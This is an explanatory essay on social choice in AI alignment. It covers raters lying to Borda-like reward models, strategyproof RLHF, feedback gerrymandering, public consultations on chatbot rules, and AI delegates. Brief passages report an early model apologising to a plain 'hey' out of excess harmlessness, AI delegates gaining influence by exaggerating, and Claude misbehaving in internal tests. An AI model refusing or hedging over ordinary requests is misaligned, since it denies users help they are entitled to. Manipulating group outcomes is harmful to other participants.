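Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers procedures that don't use rankings, such as grades and approval voting. Suppose a voter in an approval vote likes a neutral summary best, a recommendation second and a refusal least. If the close contest is between the summary and the recommendation, they should approve only the summary. If it is between the recommendation and the refusal, they should approve the recommendation too. Both ballots are honest, but to choose between them the voter has to guess how everyone else will vote.

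With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With single-peaked preferences, choosing the middle voter's favourite is also strategyproof. A voter on one side of the middle can't pull the result towards them by claiming a more extreme view, since their vote already counts on that side. Gibbard showed in 1978 that adding chance helps only a little, because a strategyproof lottery over options has to be a mixture of rules that one voter controls and rules with only two possible outcomes. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is an example.

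These theorems show that opportunities to gain by lying exist, but not how often they arise or whether anyone would notice them.

### Would raters lie?

Standard reward models rank answers roughly as the Borda count does, so the same trick works on them. An and Du cite a proof that this can give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 45 would claim to prefer Z to X. That would cut X's average win rate against its rivals from 77.5% to 55%, below Y's, which would stay at 72.5%.

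A paid rater could rarely do this. They would have to know that X was Y's main rival and that Z was no threat, but they usually see only a few answers at a time and don't see what other raters chose. One rater among thousands also has little influence, and many may not care about the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' responses often express no genuine preference, and someone without a preference has no reason to misrepresent one. More likely, raters would be dishonest by giving the answer they think their employer wants, especially if agreeing with the researchers helps them get hired.

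Organised groups are a bigger worry. A political campaign, or a company that wants a chatbot to praise its products, cares about the result and can coordinate many accounts. It can also test the released model and adjust its tactics. Developers who collect feedback from ordinary users are more exposed to this manipulation than those who hire raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on encouraging honest feedback typically assumes the raters are contracted professionals. It proposes using known differences in quality between models to decide how much to trust each user's choices. This should catch careless users, but a campaigner who answers honestly on everything except one issue might well pass.

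### What does honesty cost?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater can exploit a method that maximises total utility. In its example, two raters judge two answers, whose features we can think of as detail and warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.75 | 0 |

One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, *a* wins with a total utility of 1 to *b*'s 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, *a*'s reported total falls to 0.5 and *b* wins. The first rater's real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, isn't strategyproof either. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can eliminate almost all of the group's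 benefit by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no method that prevents all such gains (a "strategyproof" method) can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility. Their proof treats an election as a special case of training, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the only strategyproof methods are dictatorships and rules with two possible outcomes. Suppose each of 100 raters has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A dictator would pick their own favourite, giving an average utility of 0.01.

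To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues make an extra assumption and settle for a method that is nearly strategyproof. They fit a separate reward model to each rater, take the median of the raters' weights on each feature, and choose the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. If five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the last rater reports 50 instead of 5, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

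The extra assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently, for example by adding warmth without losing detail. With perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The model becomes as warm as possible if most raters want more warmth, and as cold as possible if most want less. Many real features, such as thoroughness and brevity, conflict, and raters may then be able to manipulate a median again.

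The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater only halves the limit on what someone could gain by lying. Part of the limit on lost utility grows with the number of raters, so a developer who doubles the raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. The LM Arena data has only a few votes per user, far fewer than the method needs.

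Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss of average utility shrinks to zero as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This holds only if the median weight approaches the average weight. If 80% of people slightly like a feature and 20% hate it, the median weight stays slightly positive however many people take part. The method resists exaggeration because it ignores strength of feeling, but for the same reason it doesn't protect a minority with a lot at stake.

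### One vector for a model's effect on everyone

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and three co-authors, takes a different approach. It sets aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy data and asks how to combine them. With each person's utility again a weighted sum of features, the paper considers a system that repeatedly chooses between two options. It then summarises the system's behaviour in one *impact vector*, which records how much more of each feature the system delivers than it would by choosing at random:

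impact = average over choices of (features of first option − features of second) × (probability of choosing the first − ½).

Suppose a chatbot faces two equally common choices. In one, the first answer has 2 more units of detail and 1 less of warmth, and the chatbot always picks it. In the other, the first answer has 2 more units of warmth, and the chatbot picks it 75% of the time. Compared with random choice, the chatbot's impact is ½ × 2 × ½ = 0.5 units of detail and ½ × (−1) × ½ + ½ × 2 × ¼ = 0 units of warmth. Someone who gives detail a weight of 3 gains 1.5, and someone who gives it a weight of −1 loses 0.5.

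A model affects people's welfare only through its impact vector. The possible vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the one with the highest total welfare is a standard optimisation problem. The developer can then find a single model that produces that vector, or comes as close to it as they like.

The paper proves that voting query by query is strategyproof. People vote between two options for each choice, and more votes for an option never make the system less likely to pick it. A person's vote on one choice affects only that choice, and their utility adds up across choices, so they do best by voting honestly on each one. The method is also unanimous, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, the system does what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when people can have any preferences over whole systems, including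 preferences about how a system's answers fit together. Additive utility excludes preferences of that kind.

*Random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences, is also strategyproof and unanimous. If the draw picks you, lying can only hurt you, and if it doesn't, your report has no effect. Drawing a new person for each choice gives the same expected impact, so random dictatorship is a special case of voting query by query in which each option's probability equals its share of the vote. The developer can give people unequal chances of being picked, as long as those chances don't depend on what people report.

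These results also show when RLHF rewards lying. For choices between two options, RLHF has the same effect as asking a random rater each time. This is strategyproof if raters' honest choices always match their preferences. But if their honest choices are somewhat inconsistent, they gain by exaggerating. For example, someone with a mild preference for warmer answers, who would naturally choose them 73% of the time, gains by choosing them every time. Unlike the Borda trick, this doesn't require knowing how others will vote.

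The two results about RLHF differ because the model uses the fitted scores differently. Here, it picks between two options with the probabilities that the scores predict. In the Borda example, the developer optimises until the model nearly always gives the top-scoring of three answers, so a voter can gain by ranking a rival answer lower than they honestly would.

### Results for kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

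In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people intensely want one outcome and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much it would lose on people's real choices in four areas.

| Choices about | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Majority's average lead, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 |
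| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 |

The losses are measured against the highest possible total, and they are larger where people disagree more. They are large enough that a developer should want evidence of manipulation before accepting them. However, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly among people in all four datasets, at least when their choices were highly consistent.

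The comparison doesn't include majority voting on each choice, which is equally strategyproof. If everyone cared equally and split 83 to 17 on every choice, majority voting would lose nothing, while following a random person would lose 34%. Majority voting seems better when preferences are about equally strong, though a permanent minority would never get its way.

The same framework lets a developer maximise total welfare while limiting harm. For example, the developer could require that nobody be worse off than under random choice, or that nobody lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. The optimisation meets such limits by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below them. In the chatbot data from 2,387 people, RLHF, random dictatorship and the rule that maximises total welfare each left some people worse off than under random choice. Harm limits prevented this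 but lowered average welfare somewhat, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences.

Harm limits bring back the incentive to lie, because people who appear to be badly harmed get more influence. A developer who uses these limits would need some way to check claims of harm, and may not be able to protect fully against both harm and dishonesty.

The results depend on utility being a weighted sum of known features. The researchers tested this by adding squared features, which allow a second unit of something to matter less than the first. Treating preferences as linear when they weren't would have reduced welfare by at most 4%. This is reassuring for these datasets, but the chatbot answers had only 15 features, which could miss much of what people care about. The guarantees also cover only individuals who misreport their own views, not someone who opens ten fake accounts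 to get ten chances in the random draw.

### Steering honest feedback

Whoever runs a consultation can bias it even if every participant is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) describes how the person who assigns answers to raters can do this by using the raters' past judgements to predict who will object to what. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. Giving Alice a health answer and Bob a political one makes the chatbot's answers look more dangerous than the reverse would. Each rater judges one answer either way, so checking how much everyone contributed would not reveal the bias.

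Liu and colleagues used existing ratings to simulate steering a model by choosing who rates what based on people's past judgements. They kept each person's workload and each answer's number of raters the same. In one test on chatbot safety, the trained model flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when assignments ignored past judgements. In another split of the same data, the figures were 5% and 0%, so the effect varies a lot. With ratings of road hazards in videos, steering could move the model's average score up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

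In the video test, using a rule that ignores judgements to make some of the assignments reduced the effect. A developer could randomise all the assignments, unless some questions need particular expertise. Publishing the assignment method would also help, because nobody can detect this kind of bias from totals per person or per group.

### Changing who counts and what they value

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) extends the concern from dishonest voting to attempts to change society itself. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts a group's combined values in the direction someone wants, whether or not the action is wrong.

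Designers can manipulate the result by counting only the views of people who are likely to agree with them, by asking loaded questions, or by choosing an aggregation rule because it produces the result they want. These choices can be hard to challenge because several options are often defensible, even if the designer picked one for a selfish reason. Baum compares the result to a sham election, which makes a decision seem more legitimate than it is. Outsiders can also hack the system or put pressure on its designers.

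Even with a fair design, people can change who takes part. Voter suppression and violence have done this in many elections, and mass-produced AI voters could do it in future. Past atrocities also affect who is alive to take part. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples, who tend to give more moral weight to nonhumans and future generations, would be a much larger share of humanity without the genocides committed against them. A system that counts everyone alive today equally would therefore still reflect the effects of those genocides.

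People can also change what others value, whether through propaganda and forced assimilation or through education and honest argument. A society that prevented all such influence couldn't correct its moral mistakes, so developers need a way to tell good influence from bad. Baum suggests asking whether an existing democratic process allows the action, whether it improves how the system includes people and measures their values, and whether it is right by some independent ethical standard.

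The independent standard matters most in extreme cases. If only living people's preferences are counted, killing opponents doesn't make the count inaccurate, and under a dictatorship there may be no democratic law against it. The objection to killing them has to come from outside the aggregation, and it can't come from a vote on what counts as manipulation, because someone could manipulate that vote too.

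Baum's remedies include law enforcement, diplomacy, better public debate and protection against hacking. In 2024, he thought systems built on social choice were mostly research projects, so governments and developers could watch for problems and respond as the stakes grew. He also suggests abandoning social choice or, more moderately, combining it with an independent standard that limits what the group's values can justify.

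Combining voting with limits on what it can decide seems the most promising, although whoever sets the limits gains power over everyone else. A short public list of limits would reduce that risk. For example, the list could bar a system from giving a group more influence because its opponents had been killed or frightened away. Voters could still decide questions such as how a chatbot discusses assisted dying.

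## What happened when the public was asked how AI should behave?

Since the late 2010s, researchers and companies have consulted groups ranging from a few people connected to a food charity to millions of website visitors. Early projects each asked about one kind of decision, such as who should get a kidney, while later ones asked how a chatbot should behave in general.

### Cars, kidneys and food donations

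The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. Each question showed two outcomes that differed in, for example, how many people would die, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also spared higher-status people, such as executives, more often than homeless people, especially in countries with more economic inequality. Anyone could take part, and the visitors were disproportionately young, male and college-educated.

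Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of these answers, from 1.3 million people, to build an automated voting system. They fitted a model to each person's answers that scores an outcome as a weighted sum of its features plus some random variation. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single model of the electorate. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome that this model scores highest.

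They proved that many voting rules, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule, would produce the same outcome. If *x* has a higher average score than *y*, any ranking with *x* above *y* is more common than the same ranking with the two swapped, so these rules all favour *x*. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the averaging, which happens before any of these rules is applied. Like adding up utilities, averaging lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with mild ones. The system was only a demonstration, but a car that used it would also inherit the public's preference for sparing executives over homeless people, unless its designers removed that preference.

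*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers first asked online workers which features of patients should matter. They then had nearly 300 others choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. They used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into scores, and young, healthy patients who rarely drank scored highest. The exchange algorithm still arranged as many transplants as possible, and used the scores only to choose between equally large sets of swaps. In simulations, this changed who got kidneys without reducing the number of transplants.

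For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that serve people in need. Its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations compared destinations that differed in distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Each participant had a model of their own views, which was either fitted to their choices or a scoring rule they wrote themselves. For each donation, the models ranked the destinations and a Borda count combined the rankings. The participants also set the voting weights, giving the most to the charity's staff and the least to donors. When the researchers ran the system on past donations, more food went to poorer areas than under the staff's own decisions, without longer drives. A human dispatcher would still choose from the top recommendations.

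WeBuildAI is the most convincing of the three because the people affected by the decisions both voted and helped choose the weights. But all three projects depended on the options sharing a short list of features, which a chatbot's answers don't.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the 1,002 participants were representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because pilot participants without it had written confused statements.

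Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. Even if all the votes had gone to those 275, they would have averaged only about 140 each.

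Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74, while one with 95% in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.67. A statement that everyone in group A liked and everyone in group B rejected would score zero, even if group A included 90% of participants. Like the Nash rule, which multiplies utilities, this scoring method gives a small group a lot of protection.

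Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In its account of *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

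The rule worked well for finding common ground, and participants agreed on most things, but it did little to resolve their disagreements. A statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare both failed for lack of support across the groups, so the constitution took neither side. The organisers also did not ask participants which principle should give way when two conflict, and left that decision to the model.

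About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, on accessibility for people with disabilities, and on what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their constitution.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
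| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Anthropic's version did slightly better on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The research paper describes this gap as barely statistically significant, but Anthropic's earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

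Some differences between the models fit the public's emphasis on objectivity. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model declined to answer political opinion questions more often than the other model did. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, so these examples are at most suggestive.

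Choices outside the constitution also affected how the models behaved. An early version responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses, because the training data gave too much weight to harmlessness. Anthropic fixed this by changing the balance of the data. Participants did not vote on that balance, although it probably affected users more than many of the principles did.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

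In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of writing principles. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of answers, in which case random ranking would score 50%. It may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's views, because the reasoning model had earlier training on human preferences and could have used them to fill gaps in the document. Disagreements were concentrated in political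 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two approaches to turn disagreements into changes, neither of them a formal voting rule. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher, unlike the automated approach, noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

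OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the guidelines on political content were among those that changed. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers without considering wider risks, such as targeted political persuasion on a mass scale. That is a fair reason for caution, but OpenAI could have told participants about the risk and asked again. It also didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

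### How far does public input reach the current documents?

Anthropic used at least one result of its experiment. In 2024, it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it replaced that list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains Anthropic's reasons. Its lead authors work at Anthropic, and several Claude models are also listed as authors. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it doesn't describe any public vote. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named in the document are Catholic clergy.

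The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises this in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). He argues that Anthropic had shown that the public could help write a constitution and would write a different one, but then published a new constitution with no reference to the experiment. He adds that publishing a document makes a company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority. This seems right, though adopting the 2023 results wouldn't have given Anthropic that authority either. A panel of 1,002 Americans can't speak for users in dozens of countries, and its members never agreed to represent anyone.

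Anthropic has since consulted more widely, but without giving participants a vote. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes "might inform" the constitution. One of these discussions led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. With the reminder, Claude misbehaved much less often in several internal tests.

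Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour and design new tests. But the respondents were all Claude users who chose to take part, a group that tends to be more positive about AI than the general public.

OpenAI's staff still write and approve its Model Spec. Any employee can propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI credits many changes to public feedback, which arrives through forms, published criticism and organised consultations. But it warned in 2025 that it would be less likely to adopt suggestions about its highest-level rules, which users can't override. The public therefore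 has the best chance of changing defaults, such as tone, that users can often change themselves.

### Can AI help people find agreement?

Reading thousands of comments takes a lot of work, and voting on a fixed list may miss a compromise that nobody has written down. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) introduced a method that uses a language model to write statements that represent a group's range of opinion.

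Suppose 100 people have described their views and the organiser wants five statements, each representing 20 people. The language model looks for the statement that would get the highest rating from its 20th most enthusiastic supporter. The organiser assigns that statement to its 20 most enthusiastic supporters, sets them aside, and repeats this with the remaining 80 people until there are five statements.

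The result has a *representation guarantee*. If any 20 people would all rate some alternative statement at or above a given level, at least one of them rates their assigned statement at or above that level too. When the first of the 20 received a statement, all of them were still waiting, so the model could have chosen the alternative. The statement it chose must therefore have been rated at or above that level by its 20th-strongest supporter, and so by everyone who received it, including that first person.

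The proof assumes that the model writes the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly, which real models only approximate. In a trial about how far chatbots should personalise their answers, more than 80 of 100 Americans felt well represented by one of five statements. This is encouraging, but the five statements describe the disagreement and don't settle it.

The *Habermas Machine*, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, instead looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse. Tessler and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Typically, five people each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each person would rank them. The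 system then combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner, using the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Participants criticised the winning draft, the system produced revised versions, and the participants voted on the result.

The Schulze method suits this task because, unlike the Borda count, it prevents near-copies of a draft from helping or hurting the other drafts, as long as everyone ranks the copies next to each other.

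Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Both effects are modest, but the system can serve many groups at once, which human mediators can't.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that Tessler and colleagues validated the system mainly by having people rank statements, and that people can like a statement without having deliberated well. The participants never argued directly with one another, so someone might accept a vague compromise without learning why others disagree. I think an acceptable compromise is still worth having when writing a chatbot policy, if it's specific enough to determine what the chatbot does.

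### Sending an AI delegate

Both methods still require people to write down their views on each issue. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI delegates could take part on people's behalf. A delegate interviews someone and then represents them in a discussion with other AI agents.

The researchers first had delegates representing simulated people write policies on governing swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the delegates reached agreement at the earliest possible point. They probably agreed too easily, so the researchers switched to a task with real trade-offs, in which the delegates had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

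In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three methods in random order, on different topics:

- Taking part directly, in a discussion with four AI agents that played other people.
- Sending a delegate to a similar discussion.
- Giving their views to a single AI model, which wrote the policy on its own.

Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches a questionnaire that participants completed after each method. Delegates closed only about 58% of the satisfaction gap when participants compared the three methods side by side at the end, and about 40% in ratings given during the process. Delegates and direct participation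 didn't differ significantly in perceived fairness.

Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer delegates to a discussion with other people, but nobody in the study took part in such a discussion, because even the direct method involved only one human. Participants may also have learned slightly less from the arguments when a delegate spoke for them. They changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points in that case, compared with 15.4 when they took part directly.

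Some delegates had more influence than others. The researchers measured influence in 5,947 further discussions, all between delegates for simulated people, by scoring how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the total difference between the two budgets, in percentage points. For example, if someone wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose 25–25–25–25, the differences add up to 40 points, so the score is 80.

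Delegates had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific amounts. Exaggerating the amounts also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Speaking later was an advantage too. Delegates based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Whether a delegate relied on logical arguments or personal stories made no significant difference.

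In a real consultation, people who could afford a better model or knew how to write better instructions might therefore get more of what they wanted, even though everyone had one delegate. The organiser could give everyone the same model, limit the length of messages and randomise the speaking order. But another AI model wrote each final budget without using a formal voting rule. The result would be easier to check if that model proposed several budgets and the people themselves voted on them.

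Delegates may also represent a narrower range of opinion than the people they stand for. *The Deliberative Deficit* found that groups of language models began with about a third as much diversity as human groups. Unlike the human groups, the models didn't move closer together through discussion.

### Who kept control?

| Project | Who set the questions | Who took part | How the project combined views | Who could overrule the result |
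| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Machine voting system | Researchers | Website visitors worldwide | Average of individual models | Researchers (demonstration only) |
| Kidney study | Researchers, after asking which features matter | Online workers | Bradley-Terry scores, used to break ties | Researchers (simulation only) |
| WeBuildAI | Researchers, with participants' advice | People involved with one charity | Weighted Borda count | The charity's dispatcher |
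| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after 21 examples | 1,002 American adults | Product of two groups' approval | The organisers |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Comparison with the Model Spec, then review | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine | Researchers | People in the United Kingdom | Schulze method, then a vote | Nobody (no decision at stake) |
| AI delegates | Researchers | 746 American adults | A language model's draft | Nobody (no decision at stake) |

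Participants had the most freedom to raise their own concerns in Collective Constitutional AI, but the organisers still decided what was relevant. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that at the time. That decision would be harder to defend now that AI agents can send emails and use other software.

Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey also covered only a small part of AI development, and neither asked whether the company should build the chatbot at all. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify other decisions that could take public input, including what data to collect, what to train a system to achieve, and whether to build it for a given purpose. Much of this is technical, so they suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent the public where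 necessary.

Organisers need some power to overrule the public. A carmaker that followed the Moral Machine's results exactly would sacrifice homeless people to save executives. In 2017, a German government commission had already ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex. But an organiser with an unlimited veto can keep only the results it likes. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand which questions the vote will settle and on what grounds it may reject an answer. It could then ask the participants to approve the final wording, which would cost little compared with the consultation.

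## Are preferences the right thing to aggregate?

Public consultations and RLHF mostly record which answers or statements people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but that satisfying them is the wrong goal for an AI system.

Their first complaint is that a preference ranks one option above another without recording the reason. Suppose two people want a chatbot to refuse to discuss assisted dying with them. One fears that frank answers put pressure on disabled people, and the other finds the subject depressing. Only the first is likely to object to frank answers in other people's chats, but a developer couldn't predict that from their identical rankings.

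Preferences can also reflect things that people don't value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a record of someone's choices mixes values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours might want to be in touch with friends, but the data shows only that they kept scrolling.

Preferences also change as people learn new facts, lower their hopes to fit what is available, or take up a new way of life. This matters most for an assistant that serves someone for years. If its goal is to satisfy whatever the person currently wants, it may achieve this by nudging them towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

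People don't always have a preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two, but they aren't indifferent, because an extra $100 for moving wouldn't be enough to decide the choice. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each option a score, and two scores must either tie or rank one option higher.

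### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each system follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. It wouldn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another, and it would help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It would leave people free to change their values, and it would refuse to harm others directly.

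They think RLHF already works partly like this. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. The raters then apply a standard, more like examiners than voters. I find this persuasive as a description of many rating tasks, though it fits badly where a website asks users which of two answers they like better.

Researchers rarely distinguish preferences from values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while only 9% based values on principles. Most (91%) didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

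These figures probably exaggerate how much the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues began with papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so a focus on preferences was likely from the start. The papers were also hard to code. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but much of that agreement could be chance, since they scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the examples of principle-based work, *Distributional Preference Learning* and *MaxMin-RLHF*, present methods that learn from people's comparisons. Still, the main finding is large enough to hold even if many papers were miscoded, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, also describes the use of the term "value alignment" as imprecise.

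### The case against aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument against aggregating preferences has four steps, and each grants what the one before disputed.

1. Developers may collect the wrong preferences. If they ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. That says something about the users' enjoyment, but little about whether they think such a model would be right overall. Similarly, if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, counting all raters equally will produce a model that lets the tropes through.
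2. Even the right preferences may not add up. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumes that each person can rank every option and that different people's utilities are comparable.
3. Even if they did add up, finding the best outcome would be intractable. A single system would have to infer everyone's preferences and plan for all of them at once, which is the old problem of central planning. Markets can sometimes do the same job with exponentially less computation.
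4. Even if the computation were possible, nobody in a position to build such a system would have a reason to make it impartial. AI companies depend on investors and governments. A system with that much power would more likely impose its creators' values.

The last two steps are good arguments against one machine that runs the world to maximise everyone's satisfaction, but weak arguments against a panel that votes on how a chatbot should handle assisted dying. The second of these steps applies to methods that add up utilities, but not to a simple majority vote between two policies.

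The first step applies to such a panel, but it supports asking better questions and choosing raters more carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this. They suggest giving more say to the people a harm would affect most, and perhaps a veto to copyright holders. Both are ways of aggregating views with unequal weights.

### Who chooses the norms?

An obvious objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a group has to choose the norms, and its members will disagree. A nurse, a librarian and a priest may all be good at helping people, but they would answer a question about assisted dying differently. The idea of a good assistant doesn't determine which of them a chatbot should resemble.

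Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the norms it follows. If negotiation fails, they suggest, the system could follow the norms that people *would* agree to if they bargained. Each side could also run its own system if it hardly affects outsiders; otherwise, the sides would at least have a reason to agree on minimal safety standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on a few norms than on a scale for ranking every possible outcome.

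That last expectation seems right, but people tend to disagree where agreement is most needed. In Anthropic's public consultation, participants agreed on a great deal, but competing statements about individual liberty and the common good were both excluded. Hypothetical bargaining alone doesn't resolve such disagreements, because its result depends on what each side would get if the talks failed.

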